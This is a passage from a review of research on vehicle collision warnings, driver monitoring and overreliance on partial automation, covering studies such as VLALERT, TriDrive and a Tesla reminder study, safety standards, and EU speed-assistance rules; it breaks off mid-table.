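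Drivers had to respond to avoid a crash only the last time the car ahead braked hard. Three of the 20 drivers with graded warnings crashed, compared with seven of the 20 with single-stage warnings. That difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14), but drivers with graded warnings also kept a larger safety margin when the car ahead braked hard, which is a more sensitive measure. They received seven times as many warnings but showed no sign of responding worse as a result. In a second experiment, drivers trusted graded warnings more than single-stage ones and found the vibrating seat less annoying than the sound. Hoffman, Lee and Hayes likewise report in *Driver Preference of Collision Warning Strategy and Modality* that drivers preferred graded vibration to vibration that warned only of imminent collisions.

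It is less clear whether escalation itself helped, because the graded warning also gave drivers an earlier sign that the car ahead was braking. A single mild warning at the same moment might have worked as well. Grading also makes needless warnings milder but can make them much more frequent, and forty-five minutes is too short to show whether drivers would tire of a seat that vibrates whenever the car ahead brakes.

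Jones tested a two-stage warning on 24 drivers in a simulator who also had to find places on a paper map. A yellow frame appeared on the screen at an early threshold. A sound and a yellow bar followed at a late threshold, when the driver had to act to avoid a crash. The frame stayed in a fixed place above the dashboard in one version, and surrounded the hazard and moved with it in the other.

| Warning system | Dangerous events that reached the late threshold | Collisions |
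|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 48 (46%) | 2 |
| Late warning only | 23 of 48 (48%) | 3 |
| Fixed frame, then late warning | 20 of 48 (42%) | 2 |
| Frame around the hazard, then late warning | 12 of 48 (25%) | 1 |

The early warning made little difference unless it showed drivers where to look. With the moving frame, significantly fewer events reached the late threshold than with any other system. Once an event reached that threshold, drivers avoided a collision about nine times in ten with every system, so the moving frame's advantage came from the earlier stage. This fits Lees and Lee's finding that drivers respond better to a warning when they can see its cause.

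Designers can also fit the timing to the driver. In *Potential Benefits of an Adaptive Forward Collision Warning System*, Jamson, Lai and Carsten tested two collision warnings with 45 drivers in a simulator, one with fixed timing and one that adjusted to each driver's reaction time. Both improved safety. By Jones's braking formula, a driver at 60 mph who reacts half a second faster can get the warning 44 feet later, so more conflicts can resolve before it sounds. But a driver who usually reacts quickly may be slow when tired or on the phone, and a warning timed for their usual reaction would then come too late.

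### Suppressing warnings to attentive drivers

An early road test cut warnings sharply by adjusting them to where the driver was facing. LeBlanc, Eby and colleagues (2008), in *On-Road Evaluation of the SAVE-IT Vehicle Prototype*, used a Buick with a camera on the steering column that measured which way the driver's head was turned. The lane departure warning stayed silent if the driver had faced forward at any time in the previous two seconds. The collision warning came later than usual if the driver had just been facing forward, and earlier than usual if the driver had faced away for more than about a second. The delay often eliminated the collision warning, because by then the driver had begun to brake or one of the vehicles had moved aside.

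Twelve drivers covered about 2,000 miles on public roads, roughly half of them with the attention-aware version.

| Warning | Standard version | Attention-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure | 93 (9.0 per 100 miles) | 10 (1.0 per 100 miles) |
| Forward collision | 62 (6.0 per 100 miles) | 23 (2.4 per 100 miles) |

The benefit varied between drivers, and one got eight collision warnings with each version. The collision figures may also overstate what suppression would do in a production car, because the developers deliberately made the standard warning sound early so that drivers would hear it often enough. Its timing was based on a driver taking 2.6 seconds to react and then braking at 0.5 g. At 60 mph, the warning would sound more than five seconds before the car reached a stopped vehicle, when many conflicts will still resolve on their own.

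In test-track trials where the car ahead braked by surprise, the attention-aware version seemed to give inattentive drivers more time. But LeBlanc and colleagues worried that the system would wrongly judge some drivers to be attentive and warn them too late. They thought some such errors were probably inevitable with the technology of the time. The system did not account for whether the driver's head was up or down, so someone reading a phone in their lap could count as facing the road. A drowsy driver who faced forward while drifting out of the lane would get no lane warning, so the researchers suggested adding a drowsiness detector.

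Newer cameras can track the eyes, which should catch some drivers with a phone in their lap, but they can't show whether the driver has understood what is ahead. The Buick's two-second rule would have classed the driver in the San Antonio BlueCruise crash as attentive for the final five seconds, because his looks at the screen were so short. Suppressing warnings based on gaze would also delay or withhold them for drivers like those in Victor and colleagues' study who crashed into an object while looking at it.

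Braking is a better sign than gaze that the driver has noticed a hazard, but it is not conclusive. A driver who is slowing gently for a junction may not have seen that the car ahead has stopped. A system could reduce this risk by cancelling the warning only if the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a collision.

Drivers were less enthusiastic about the quieter system than might be expected from the numbers. When LeBlanc and colleagues asked directly, the drivers showed no clear preference for either version, although they favoured the attention-aware warnings in six areas and the standard ones in only one. With 12 drivers and limited time in the car, the study could easily have missed a real preference.

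### How VLALERT waits for more evidence

VLALERT, the dashcam system from Wang and colleagues, makes waiting an explicit choice. Each second, it goes through six steps:

1. It selects eight frames from the recent video.
2. A vision-language model writes a short phrase of safety evidence for each frame, for example that a truck ahead is braking hard.
3. One small neural network uses the model's internal representation of those phrases to estimate the danger. A second network combines this estimate with the previous action and gives a probability to each of three actions: silent, observe and alert.
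4. Fixed rules pick the action. After silence, the system can go straight to alert only if the probability of alert is above 60%. Otherwise it observes if observe and alert together exceed 50%, and stays silent if they don't. After observe or alert, it simply takes the most probable action.
5. The action sets which frames the model sees next. After silence, they are spread thinly over a long period, which gives context. After an alert, they are packed into a short period, which shows fast movement. After observe, the system uses a mixture.
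6. The driver gets a warning only after two alert seconds in a row, and no new warning can follow for three seconds.

Suppose a hazard appears after a period of silence and the model puts the probability of alert at 55% for three seconds in a row. The system observes in the first second, chooses alert in the second and third, and warns the driver two seconds after the hazard first registered. A car at 60 mph travels 176 feet in that time. If the probability had been 70% from the start, the warning would have come one second sooner. These rules remove false alarms that last only one second, but the two-second delay is more than half of the 3.2 seconds that Jones's quick driver needs to stop for a stationary object.

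The observe action seems to add little. Wang and colleagues retrained the network that picks the action to choose only between silent and alert, relabelling every observe example as one or the other. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged seconds that are correct with the share of dangerous seconds flagged, was 0.256 with three actions and 0.254 or 0.255 with two. Including the observe action improved the system's ranking of dangerous seconds above safe ones slightly more than it improved F1. This comparison kept the video features fixed, so it does not measure any benefit from looking at different frames. The training data may also limit what the model can learn about waiting, since one of the four datasets supplied 95% of the observe examples.

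### What the utility score rewards

Wang and colleagues compare systems with a Driver-Aware Utility Score (DAUS):

DAUS = (*M* × *R* × *P* × *U*)<sup>1/4</sup>

*M* is ranking quality, or how well the system ranks dangerous moments above safe ones at various times before an accident. *R* is coverage, the share of videos with a dangerous event in which the system issues an alert. *P* is precision, the share of flagged seconds that are correct. *U* is the average lead time divided by a target, capped at 1. The score multiplies these four values, so a system that fails completely on one gets zero.

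VLALERT scored 0.4878, and the best rival, Open-BADAS, scored 0.4752. The values of *U* below follow from the other figures.

| | VLALERT | Open-BADAS |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking quality, *M* | 0.503 | 0.512 |
| Coverage, *R* | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| Precision, *P* | 0.188 | 0.184 |
| Lead time, *U* | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| DAUS | 0.4878 | 0.4752 |

VLALERT is designed to hold back uncertain warnings, but nearly all of its advantage comes from warning earlier, because the first three qualities multiply to almost the same number for both systems. If the target is five seconds, the length of the benchmark's alert period, VLALERT's average lead time is about 3.4 seconds, compared with about 3.1 for the other system.

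Even VLALERT's lead of less than 3% is uncertain, because it could partly come from how Wang and colleagues tuned the systems. They chose VLALERT's 60% threshold to maximize DAUS on the same videos they used for the comparison, but they tuned the competing systems to maximize a different measure.

The formula also reflects a judgement about what matters to drivers, although no drivers helped to set it. It weights precision and coverage equally, so doubling either one raises the score by 19%. A designer who thinks a missed crash is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless warning would give more weight to coverage, and a driver who is about to switch the system off because of needless warnings would give more to precision.

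### What does a precision of 0.188 mean?

Of the seconds of video that VLALERT flagged as alert, 18.8% fell within a labelled danger period, usually the five seconds before a crash or similar event. The other published scores imply that about 12% of all seconds in the test fell within such a period, and that VLALERT flagged about 71% of the dangerous seconds and 41% of the rest.

This precision would be lower on real roads, where danger is much rarer than in the benchmark. Of the 1,219 test videos, 794 contain a dangerous event, whereas the Michigan drivers got a warning of a possible impending crash about once in 3,500 miles. At the error rates measured in the test, if only 1 second in 10,000 were dangerous, about 1 flagged second in 5,800 would be correct. VLALERT would probably flag fewer seconds on quiet roads, since many of the harmless seconds in the test come from videos that end in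 a crash. But even if it flagged harmless seconds a hundred times less often, fewer than 2% of its flagged seconds would be correct.

In these videos, 81.2% of the flagged seconds were false, but the share of false warnings a driver would hear could be higher or lower, because a warning sounds only after two flagged seconds in a row. Suppose the system flags one dangerous stretch of five seconds and 20 harmless seconds, for a precision of 20%. If the harmless seconds are all isolated, the driver hears one true warning and no false ones. If they come in ten separate pairs, the driver hears one true warning and ten false ones, so 91% of the warnings are false at the same precision. Some of the seconds counted as false may also be useful, since an alert six seconds before a crash falls outside the danger period and counts as an error. The number of warnings per hour or per mile would be more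 informative about alert fatigue than precision, but the main results do not include it.

Wang and colleagues also tested VLALERT on 221 clips in which a driver took over from Level 2 assistance because of a hazard. It flagged an alert in the five seconds before the takeover in 88.7% of the clips, compared with 74.2% for Open-BADAS. This result may be weaker than it looks, because a system that flagged 41% of seconds at random would flag at least one second in five 93% of the time. The real figure for chance would be lower because neighbouring seconds look alike, but it is hard to say how much lower without similar clips of uneventful driving.

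Takeovers are also a flawed standard because in every one of these clips the driver noticed the hazard and acted without VLALERT's help. Many of the alerts that count as successes would have been unnecessary, and a camera that faces only the road can't show which ones.

### TriDrive: better warnings, more annoyance

TriDrive does monitor the driver, combining a cabin camera with data on the road and the car's movements (Wang, Yang and colleagues, *Joint Driver, Vehicle, and Road Modeling for Forecasting and Driver Monitoring*, 2026). Two of VLALERT's three developers also worked on it. A glance at a phone may be harmless at a red light, for example, but deserve a warning once the car creeps towards the one in front. Five times a second, a small classifier uses 77 measurements of the current situation and the recent past to decide whether to warn. The researchers trained it on moments that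 people had labelled as deserving a warning or not.

They then compared it on the road with openpilot, open-source driving-assistance software whose monitoring system mainly tracks the driver's attention. Fourteen people drove the same route in their own cars with each system. The two systems ran on devices that looked the same, and the drivers didn't know which was which. The devices recorded 8.4 hours in total. Afterwards, the drivers rated each system's warnings from 1 to 7.

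| Rating | TriDrive minus openpilot | Drivers who rated both |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | +1.79 | 14 |
| Timely | +2.67 | 12 |
| Annoying | +1.17 | 12 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Seven drivers preferred TriDrive, four preferred openpilot and three had no preference. This split is too close to show which one drivers in general would choose.

The individual ratings suggest that drivers' preferences depend little on whether the warnings are apt. All four drivers who preferred openpilot rated TriDrive's warnings at least as appropriate and timely as openpilot's. Two of them rated openpilot's annoyance at 1 and TriDrive's at 5, and a third gave TriDrive a 6. No driver found TriDrive less annoying than openpilot. Drivers mentioned frequent warnings and loud sounds in their comments, but Wang and colleagues observe that they did not complain of warnings in the wrong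 situations.

Improving accuracy alone may not cure alert fatigue. Drivers can agree that a warning fits the situation and still not want it, as many do with correct speed warnings. Better timing may even increase annoyance if it lets the system issue warnings in more situations.

But the ratings do not show that TriDrive was accurate. In a separate offline test, a five-member panel reviewed recorded clips and judged whether a warning was justified. At a setting that gave about 13 warnings an hour, the researchers estimate that only 29% of the classifier's warnings were justified in manual driving, and 30% with assistance on. These estimates are very uncertain (the range for manual driving is 8% to 78%), and the panel may have been stricter than the drivers. Still, some of the annoyance on the road could have come from unnecessary warnings, in which case better accuracy would still help.

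The study also can't separate the quality of the warnings from their number, because it doesn't fully compare how many each system gave. Wang and colleagues say that a system that warns about the road as well as the driver will warn more often. They also recorded 5.9 hours with the TriDrive device but only 2.5 with the openpilot one. The extra annoyance could therefore come from more warnings, louder ones or longer exposure. The low timeliness ratings for openpilot are also hard to interpret, since the researchers did not distract the drivers on purpose and attentive drivers may have triggered few warnings.

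A fairer comparison would set both systems to the same volume and the same number of warnings per hour. If TriDrive were then no more annoying than openpilot, its developers could focus on removing the least useful warnings. If it were still more annoying, they would have to look at the sound or the display. One driver who was not a native speaker had already asked for symbols and colours because the text took too long to read. The comparison would also have to last for weeks, because a rating after one short drive can't show whether the driver later starts to ignore the warnings or turns them off.

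## What keeps drivers from relying too much?

Better-timed warnings do little for a driver who has stopped checking because the car nearly always handles the situation. The four main responses are to escalate attention reminders until the car withdraws its help, show the system's confidence or limits, train drivers before they start, and ask for the driver's own judgement before giving advice. Reminders and practice have changed what drivers do. The evidence for showing limits is partly about self-reported trust, and the evidence for asking first comes from studies of desk tasks, not driving.

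### Reminders that end in a lockout

A reminder interrupts a driver who seems to have stopped supervising. A lockout penalizes a driver for ignoring reminders by turning off the assistance for the rest of the trip. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used Level 2 assistance as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders.

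These cars measured a driver's attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected too little force, a grey icon, a flashing blue light and a written instruction appeared on the central screen. A tone sounded up to 15 seconds later, and more tones up to 10 seconds after that. Finally, a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed and Autopilot locked the driver out. Before that, the driver could end the sequence by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

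Drivers stopped 98% of the reminders at the first, silent stage. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of an initial reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
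| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Escalations fell by 64% and initial reminders ended sooner, so drivers clearly learned something. But they do not seem to have learned to pay attention, because the behaviour that the sensor could not measure mostly got worse. Around the initial reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks, and the share spent on phones, food and other activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Drivers who let go of the wheel after a reminder did so about a second sooner, and in 3% of cases they had ended the reminder with a knee or another part of the body.

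David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that drivers who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do just that.

The evidence on where drivers looked is more mixed. Glances down or over the shoulder rose by 9 points, but glances at the central screen fell by 8, so time spent looking at the road probably changed little. The researchers also couldn't code glances for about a third of the initial reminders because of darkness, sunglasses and other problems.

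Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from drivers learning to satisfy the sensor. However, nobody in the study drove without reminders, so the reminders may still have slowed a decline that would have happened anyway as drivers got used to the car. In a related study of 29 people with a Volvo S90, all three groups did more distracting things with the assistance on than with it off. The only group with updated reminders did not get worse over the month, but it was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. IIHS reports that the researchers could not say whether the software explained the differences between groups.

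Lockouts may deter drivers more than reminders do, because regular users find them much more unpleasant. The driver with 12 lockouts responded faster over time, but there were so few other cases that the fall from nine to one largely reflects that driver's behavior. Three of the four locked-out drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, which suggests that they missed or misunderstood the message.

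A lockout also creates risks. The car slows down in a live lane, and then someone who has just failed to supervise it has to drive. *Adaptive automation* describes the opposite design, in which the person drives and the automation takes over if they become distracted. This removes the dull task of supervising, but a driver who knows about the backup could come to rely on it too.

### Cameras against steering-wheel sensors

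A camera can check where the driver is looking, which a steering-wheel sensor can't. For *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), the American motoring association AAA compared the two in 2020 and 2021 models. The Cadillac Escalade and Subaru Forester used cameras, and the Hyundai Santa Fe and Tesla Model 3 used steering-wheel sensors. Four researchers drove them on a California toll road with their hands off the wheel and their eyes on a marker inside the car, while a colleague watched the traffic.

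The cameras produced an alert after 5 to 8 seconds on average, about 50 seconds sooner than the wheel sensors. Darkness made no notable difference. AAA also reports that drivers were engaged about five times as much with the cameras, but this is the same result in another form. The researchers looked up for about five seconds after every alert, and AAA counted exactly five, so with *t* seconds of inattention before each alert,

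engagement = 5 / (5 + *t*)

This gives 38% to 50% for the cameras and about 8% for the wheel sensors. Ordinary drivers might look up for much less than five seconds, as the driver in the San Antonio BlueCruise crash did.

When the researchers tried to fool the systems without any tools, they went more than two minutes between alerts in cars with camera-based systems and more than five in cars with steering-wheel sensors. The researchers were experts who practised on each car, but owners have much longer to learn.

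Kazmierczak (2022), who presented the AAA tests, reports that neither type of monitoring switched the assistance off. The researchers always responded to alerts at once, and a lockout like Tesla's penalizes slow responses, not frequent inattention. Kazmierczak suggests disabling the assistance after a set number of initial alerts. That would also have disabled it for the Tesla drivers who looked away often but always nudged the wheel in time.

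Steering-wheel sensors also needlessly remind drivers who are already holding the wheel. Mueller and colleagues found that drivers had at least one hand on the wheel before 52% of the initial reminders for which hand position could be coded. One Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to get the car to detect his or her hands without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

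The best design would probably check both the driver's hands and eyes, but cars often miss one or the other. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Ford's systems immediately alerted the driver when something covered the lens or the driver's face, but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy. BMW's system detected hands off the wheel but did not react to a covered lens.

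Some drivers still seem to get past the monitoring. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers using hats or sunglasses to interfere with it. The videos can't show how common this is, because people post what is unusual.

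Even perfect monitoring of hands and eyes would miss some overreliance, because a driver can watch the road and still wait for the car to act. Some drivers did this in the test-track study by Victor and colleagues.

### Showing what the car can't do

If the car displayed its confidence level or the limit it was approaching, drivers could lower their trust before a failure instead of after one. Liu and Hiraoka propose combining an estimate of the driver's trust with a prediction of whether the automation can handle what lies ahead. The car could then respond only when the driver's trust is high and the automation is unlikely to cope.

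A confidence display is itself a warning system, so the driver can rely on the absence of a warning. Suppose a car fails ten times and the driver catches eight of the failures without a display. With one, she might catch 95% of the failures it flags but only 40% of the rest, because she relaxes when confidence looks high. If the display flags eight of the ten failures, she misses 1.6 on average instead of 2. If it flags only five, she misses 3.25. On these invented numbers, the display has to flag more than about 73% of failures to reduce the number she misses.

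That standard is hard to meet because the car doesn't detect some of the worst failures. Software that mistakes a stopped vehicle for a bridge may give a high confidence score until the impact.

Fixed limits are easier to show drivers than limits that vary with conditions. A Ford with BlueCruise, for example, could have shown a symbol above 65 mph to remind the driver that the car might not slow down for a stopped vehicle. Other limits depend on conditions that a camera or map may recognize. The simulator study *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* used four such conditions: bends, traffic jams, erased road markings and fog. Its participants had read about all four in a tutorial, so they knew more about the car's limits than many owners would.

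A display can only work if people act on what they learn about reliability, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 people 30 videos of takeover situations, with a system that was 95%, 80% or 70% accurate. The researchers had first led some participants to trust the system too much and others too little. Both groups' trust ratings soon matched the system's accuracy, but their behaviour still depended on which group they had started in, so a designer who measured only ratings would have concluded that the overtrust had gone.

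Experiencing a car's limits seems to affect drivers' behaviour more than learning about them from a symbol on a screen. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, people who repeatedly drove a car that sometimes reached its limits reported less trust than people whose car did not. They also seemed to take fewer long glances away from the road, such as those over 1.5 seconds, though their total time looking away was about the same. Fewer long glances are a gain, but the limits also forced these drivers to take over now and then, which a symbol does not. That practice could have kept them alert even if they had learned nothing about the car's reliability.

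### Instruction before the first drive

A short introduction can change how people use automation. Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler gave 40 people one of two introductions before a 17-minute simulated drive in a Level 3 car. According to *Driver Research*, a blog post by the simulator company FAAC, both introductions included a video, a written overview and a two-minute practice drive. The researchers wanted to lower one group's trust, so its video ended with a harmless takeover and its overview said takeovers could happen at any time. The other group read that takeovers were unlikely. In the practice drive, the first group had to take over at short notice to avoid a disabled vehicle, while the second took over on an empty road.

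Drivers who got the trust-promoting introduction reported more trust, looked at the road less and spent more time on another task than the other group. When they had to take over to avoid an obstacle, they were 1.15 seconds slower on average, and a car at 60 mph covers about 100 feet in that time. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did.

These differences in behaviour are large for a few minutes of preparation, but lower trust may not have caused them. The successful group had just practised an emergency much like the one in the test. FAAC calls the other group a control group, but it had heard reassuring things about the car. Because no group received a neutral introduction, the experiment can't show whether caution helped or reassurance did harm. Both are plausible, and harm from reassurance would matter for car advertising.

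Other research also supports practice. In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020), 84 people in a driving simulator study prepared with a video or one of two virtual-reality versions. Interactive practice in virtual reality led to faster takeovers in both critical and non-critical situations. Takeover times also fell over the drives and then levelled off. Earlier research had found that preparation helped most at the first takeover. Even a temporary advantage could be useful, because a driver may get only one chance to learn from a real emergency. One earlier study found that written instructions improved performance, but another found that they did not give people a good enough understanding to judge when to take over.

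Instruction seems weakest against habits that form later. Mueller and colleagues' participants had half an hour of teaching in the parked Tesla and an hour on the road, far more than a dealer usually offers. They still took their hands off the wheel more each week. Plain instructions also did not prevent the crashes in Victor and colleagues' study.

It is also unclear who would train drivers. George Nasser, whose simulator study found that confident drivers reacted late, argues in Downes's article that expecting training with every new car is unrealistic and that the problem should be solved through design. Liu and Hiraoka raise the idea of a separate licence for automated systems, but concede that it would require manufacturers to agree on a common design. Software updates would make any training course go out of date faster.

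### Asking for the driver's answer first

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see a recommendation gives them something to compare it with. Psychologists call this kind of safeguard cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a study of AI models that check computer code, summarizes research in which cognitive forcing reduced people's overreliance on AI advice. It also cites evidence that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An explanation would therefore do little for a driver who hears a rattle, because the driver can't check the answer while driving.

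This research was done with people at desks, and its benefit may not carry over to driving. An eight-word message already takes all the time Jones's quick driver has at 60 mph, and a question also needs an answer. Feng gives a sensible general rule that a question is worthwhile only if its contribution to the driving decision outweighs the attention and time it takes. A question would almost never meet that standard in an emergency.

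When a decision can wait, asking the driver a question first does little harm. An assistant could ask a tired driver how long ago she last slept before it says whether to continue, or ask what she thinks a warning light means. But hearing her guess might lead the assistant to endorse it, and in the quiz experiment such endorsement made mistakes especially hard to correct. The assistant should therefore work out its advice before it receives her answer.

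A driver's answer to the car also has to show some thought. Feng points out that a driver who glances at roadworks and says "I'm ready" may only be complying with a request. Asking which lane is open is a better test because the car can check the reply against its sensor data, but it takes longer.

### When reminders become the problem

Reminders can also cause alert fatigue, because they are warnings too. Drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study received about 32 reminders per 100 miles, or about one every three minutes at 60 mph. That is about 30 times the rate of collision warnings in the Michigan field test. Reminders also took drivers' eyes off the road. During an initial reminder, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%, while the share spent looking at the screen that displayed the reminder rose from 12% to 32%.

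The drivers didn't show alert fatigue in its usual form, since they responded at least as quickly in the fourth week as in the first. This may be because the reminders were hard to avoid. Drivers can often turn off a lane warning they dislike and carry on as before, but these reminders stop only if the driver triggers the sensor or gives up Autopilot. Fatigue might instead lead drivers to do the least that stops the reminder, such as pushing with a knee. A month may also be too short for fatigue to develop.

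Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier reminders and faster escalation might leave less time for distraction. With a force sensor, though, drivers who already have their hands on the wheel would also get more reminders. Replacing the sensor first makes more sense, because a touch sensor could have prevented up to about half of the initial reminders while still reminding drivers whose hands were off the wheel. Mueller and colleagues also suggest adapting the sequence to each driver, based on how often reminders occur and how far they escalate. A stricter sequence could then apply to drivers like the one with 12 lockouts, but not to most others.

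Letting drivers share the steering might reduce overreliance without adding alerts. Some Level 2 systems let the driver make small corrections within the lane, while others switch off when the driver steers. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of cars that share the steering were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Most owners in both groups believed their own car shared the steering, so the difference probably comes from how the cars feel to drive rather than what owners know about them. But this is only what owners said they would do, and the Tesla study shows that what drivers do with their hands can differ greatly from the instructions within a month.

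## How are these hazards tested and regulated?

A driver can stop checking the road or heeding warnings even when nothing in the car is broken, so a car can pass every test for faults and still have these hazards. ISO 26262, the main international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, instead covers harm from malfunctions, such as a steering controller that sends the wrong command. Engineers list the dangerous events that a malfunction could cause and give each a risk class from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing.

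### Hazards with nothing broken

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argued that the standard defines a hazard too narrowly. The definition covers only harm from "malfunctioning behaviour", but a driver who thinks the automation is smarter than it is may stop monitoring a car that works exactly as designed. ISO 26262 does tell engineers to deal with foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues thought this too simple, because automation can also erode a driver's skills without any misuse. They wanted the definition to include harm caused by how driver and vehicle affect each other.

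ISO 21448, published in 2022, closes much of this gap. It covers the safety of the intended function, meaning hazards that arise even when the system works as designed. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain that the weakness may lie in the specification, such as too little braking for a given situation, or in performance, such as a detector that misses too many obstacles. Conditions such as bad weather then trigger the weakness. Ford's decision that its cruise control should ignore objects it had not detected moving when the car was travelling above 65 mph fits this description well. The software followed its specification, which became dangerous when a car was standing in a motorway lane.

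The standard also divides misuse into two kinds, which Patel and Jung summarize in *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025). Direct misuse can trigger the dangerous behaviour itself, for example when an overconfident driver uses lane keeping on a road without lines. Indirect misuse leaves the driver less able to cope or makes a crash worse, for example when someone stops watching the traffic because the car is steering.

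Indirect misuse matters because engineers rate each hazard partly by its controllability, meaning how well the people involved can avoid the harm. If they put a hazard in the lowest controllability class, for those easiest to control, they can accept the risk without analyzing its causes. Engineers who assume an attentive driver may therefore accept a risk that a complacent driver could not control. Even a driver who follows the instructions may fail to intervene. The 28% of drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' track test had been watching the road with their hands on the wheel. Their behavior is hard to call misuse, so Salay and colleagues' argument still has some merit.

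Alert fatigue fits these standards less well than overreliance does. A single false alarm rarely hurts anyone, and the harm comes later, when the driver responds slowly to a true one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose a similar idea for sensors: a detector that loses an obstacle for one video frame may do no harm, because the car can brake harder afterwards, but a long run of such errors can cause a crash. Their analysis covers sequences within a single traffic scenario and excludes misuse. An equivalent method for alert fatigue would have to track warnings and drivers' responses over months.

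### A misuse test, step by step

Patel and Jung tested one kind of misuse in a fixed simulator with a gaming steering wheel. Patel, Jung and Cakir (2025), in *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*, describe the same scenario. The simulated car drives itself, and the driver may do other things until it asks for help. The test goes as follows:

1. In clear daylight and light traffic, the car moves from the right lane of a highway to the left to overtake.
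2. The lane markings are missing, so the camera can't locate the edge of the lane and the car starts to drift out.
3. After 6.04 seconds of simulation, the car gives a visual and audible warning.
4. At 7.96 seconds, it asks the driver to take over, which the driver does by pressing a button on the wheel.
5. The driver steers back towards the middle of the lane. Taking over after more than 1.77 seconds counts as misuse, and so does steering too much or too little.
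6. The driver passes by taking over without letting the car leave the lane.

Drivers passed in 22 of 50 runs (44%). Patel and Jung give details of five runs as examples.

| Run | Time from request to takeover | Within 1.77 s | Car left the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 s | No | No |
| 2 | 2.77 s | No | No |
| 3 | 3.12 s | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1.16 s | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 3.39 s | No | Yes |

The drivers in runs 1 and 2 missed the time limit but stayed in the lane. The driver in run 4 took over quickly but turned the wheel by 32 degrees, more than twice as far as in any other run, and left the lane 1.28 seconds later. A test that measured only reaction time would have failed runs 1 and 2 and passed run 4, though five examples are too few to show how common such results are.

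The test is also a weak measure of overtrust, because it counts a slow takeover as misuse whatever the cause. A driver who is allowed to look away and needs 2.27 seconds to look up and understand the scene has not clearly misused the car. Patel and Jung do not report how many people drove or how much experience they had with the system. The method would be most useful for comparing two warning designs in the same scenario, but the 50 runs did not include such a comparison.

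### What European rules require

The EU's General Safety Regulation has required speed assistance in new models since July 2022 and in all new vehicles since July 2024. On 7 July 2026 it extended its distraction-warning requirement to all new cars and vans, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2021) sets the detailed rules on speed assistance. The Commission rejected a warning light on its own, estimating that it would be 20% less effective because drivers miss it. It considered sound very effective but annoying, so it compromised on a light followed by a sound, both of which stop if the driver ignores them. The Commission also wanted manufacturers to limit false warnings by offering easy software updates, and it gave numerical road signs priority over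 map data.

UN Regulation 171, on Level 2 assistance, requires an ignored warning to intensify until the car stops itself, whereas an ignored speed warning eventually goes silent. This difference makes sense because a speeding driver is still driving, but nobody may be supervising a Level 2 car whose driver ignores the reminders. However, the same car may give both kinds of warning, and its driver could learn from the speed warning that sounds stop if ignored.

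The 2021 act also requires data on whether drivers accept speed assistance. Manufacturers must report the share of driving time or distance with the system on, separately for each of the four permitted kinds of feedback. They must also report how often drivers override the limit and how long they wait before switching the system off. National authorities had to send the combined figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years from July 2024, and the Commission was due to assess the systems by the end of 2025. As of early December 2026, no assessment seems to be public.

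These figures could settle questions that dealership visits and surveys can't, because they should cover months of ordinary driving and distinguish sound-based systems from pedal-based ones. They may still be unrepresentative, since manufacturers can collect the data from test fleets or from owners who volunteer.

A wider evaluation of the General Safety Regulation is due in 2027. ETSC's *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026) asks for more accurate speed assistance, better distraction monitoring and rules for touchscreens. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the existing rules with the aim of simplifying them. According to ETSC, the Commission intends to exempt electric cars up to 4.2 metres long from new safety requirements for ten years. These cars would have to meet today's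 requirements but not any stricter accuracy standard, so their owners could get more false speed warnings than other drivers.

### The dispute over speed beeps

Before the Commission adopted the 2021 act, ETSC asked it to drop the cascaded sound. The law calls for "appropriate and effective feedback", and ETSC pointed out that nobody had tested the cascade in a simulator or on the road. The nearest evidence was a 2020 simulator study that ETSC had commissioned from the University of Leeds. Thirty drivers drove a 14.3 km route without assistance and then with each of five designs. They rated the designs on scales from −2 to 2.

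| Design | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.61 | −0.78 |
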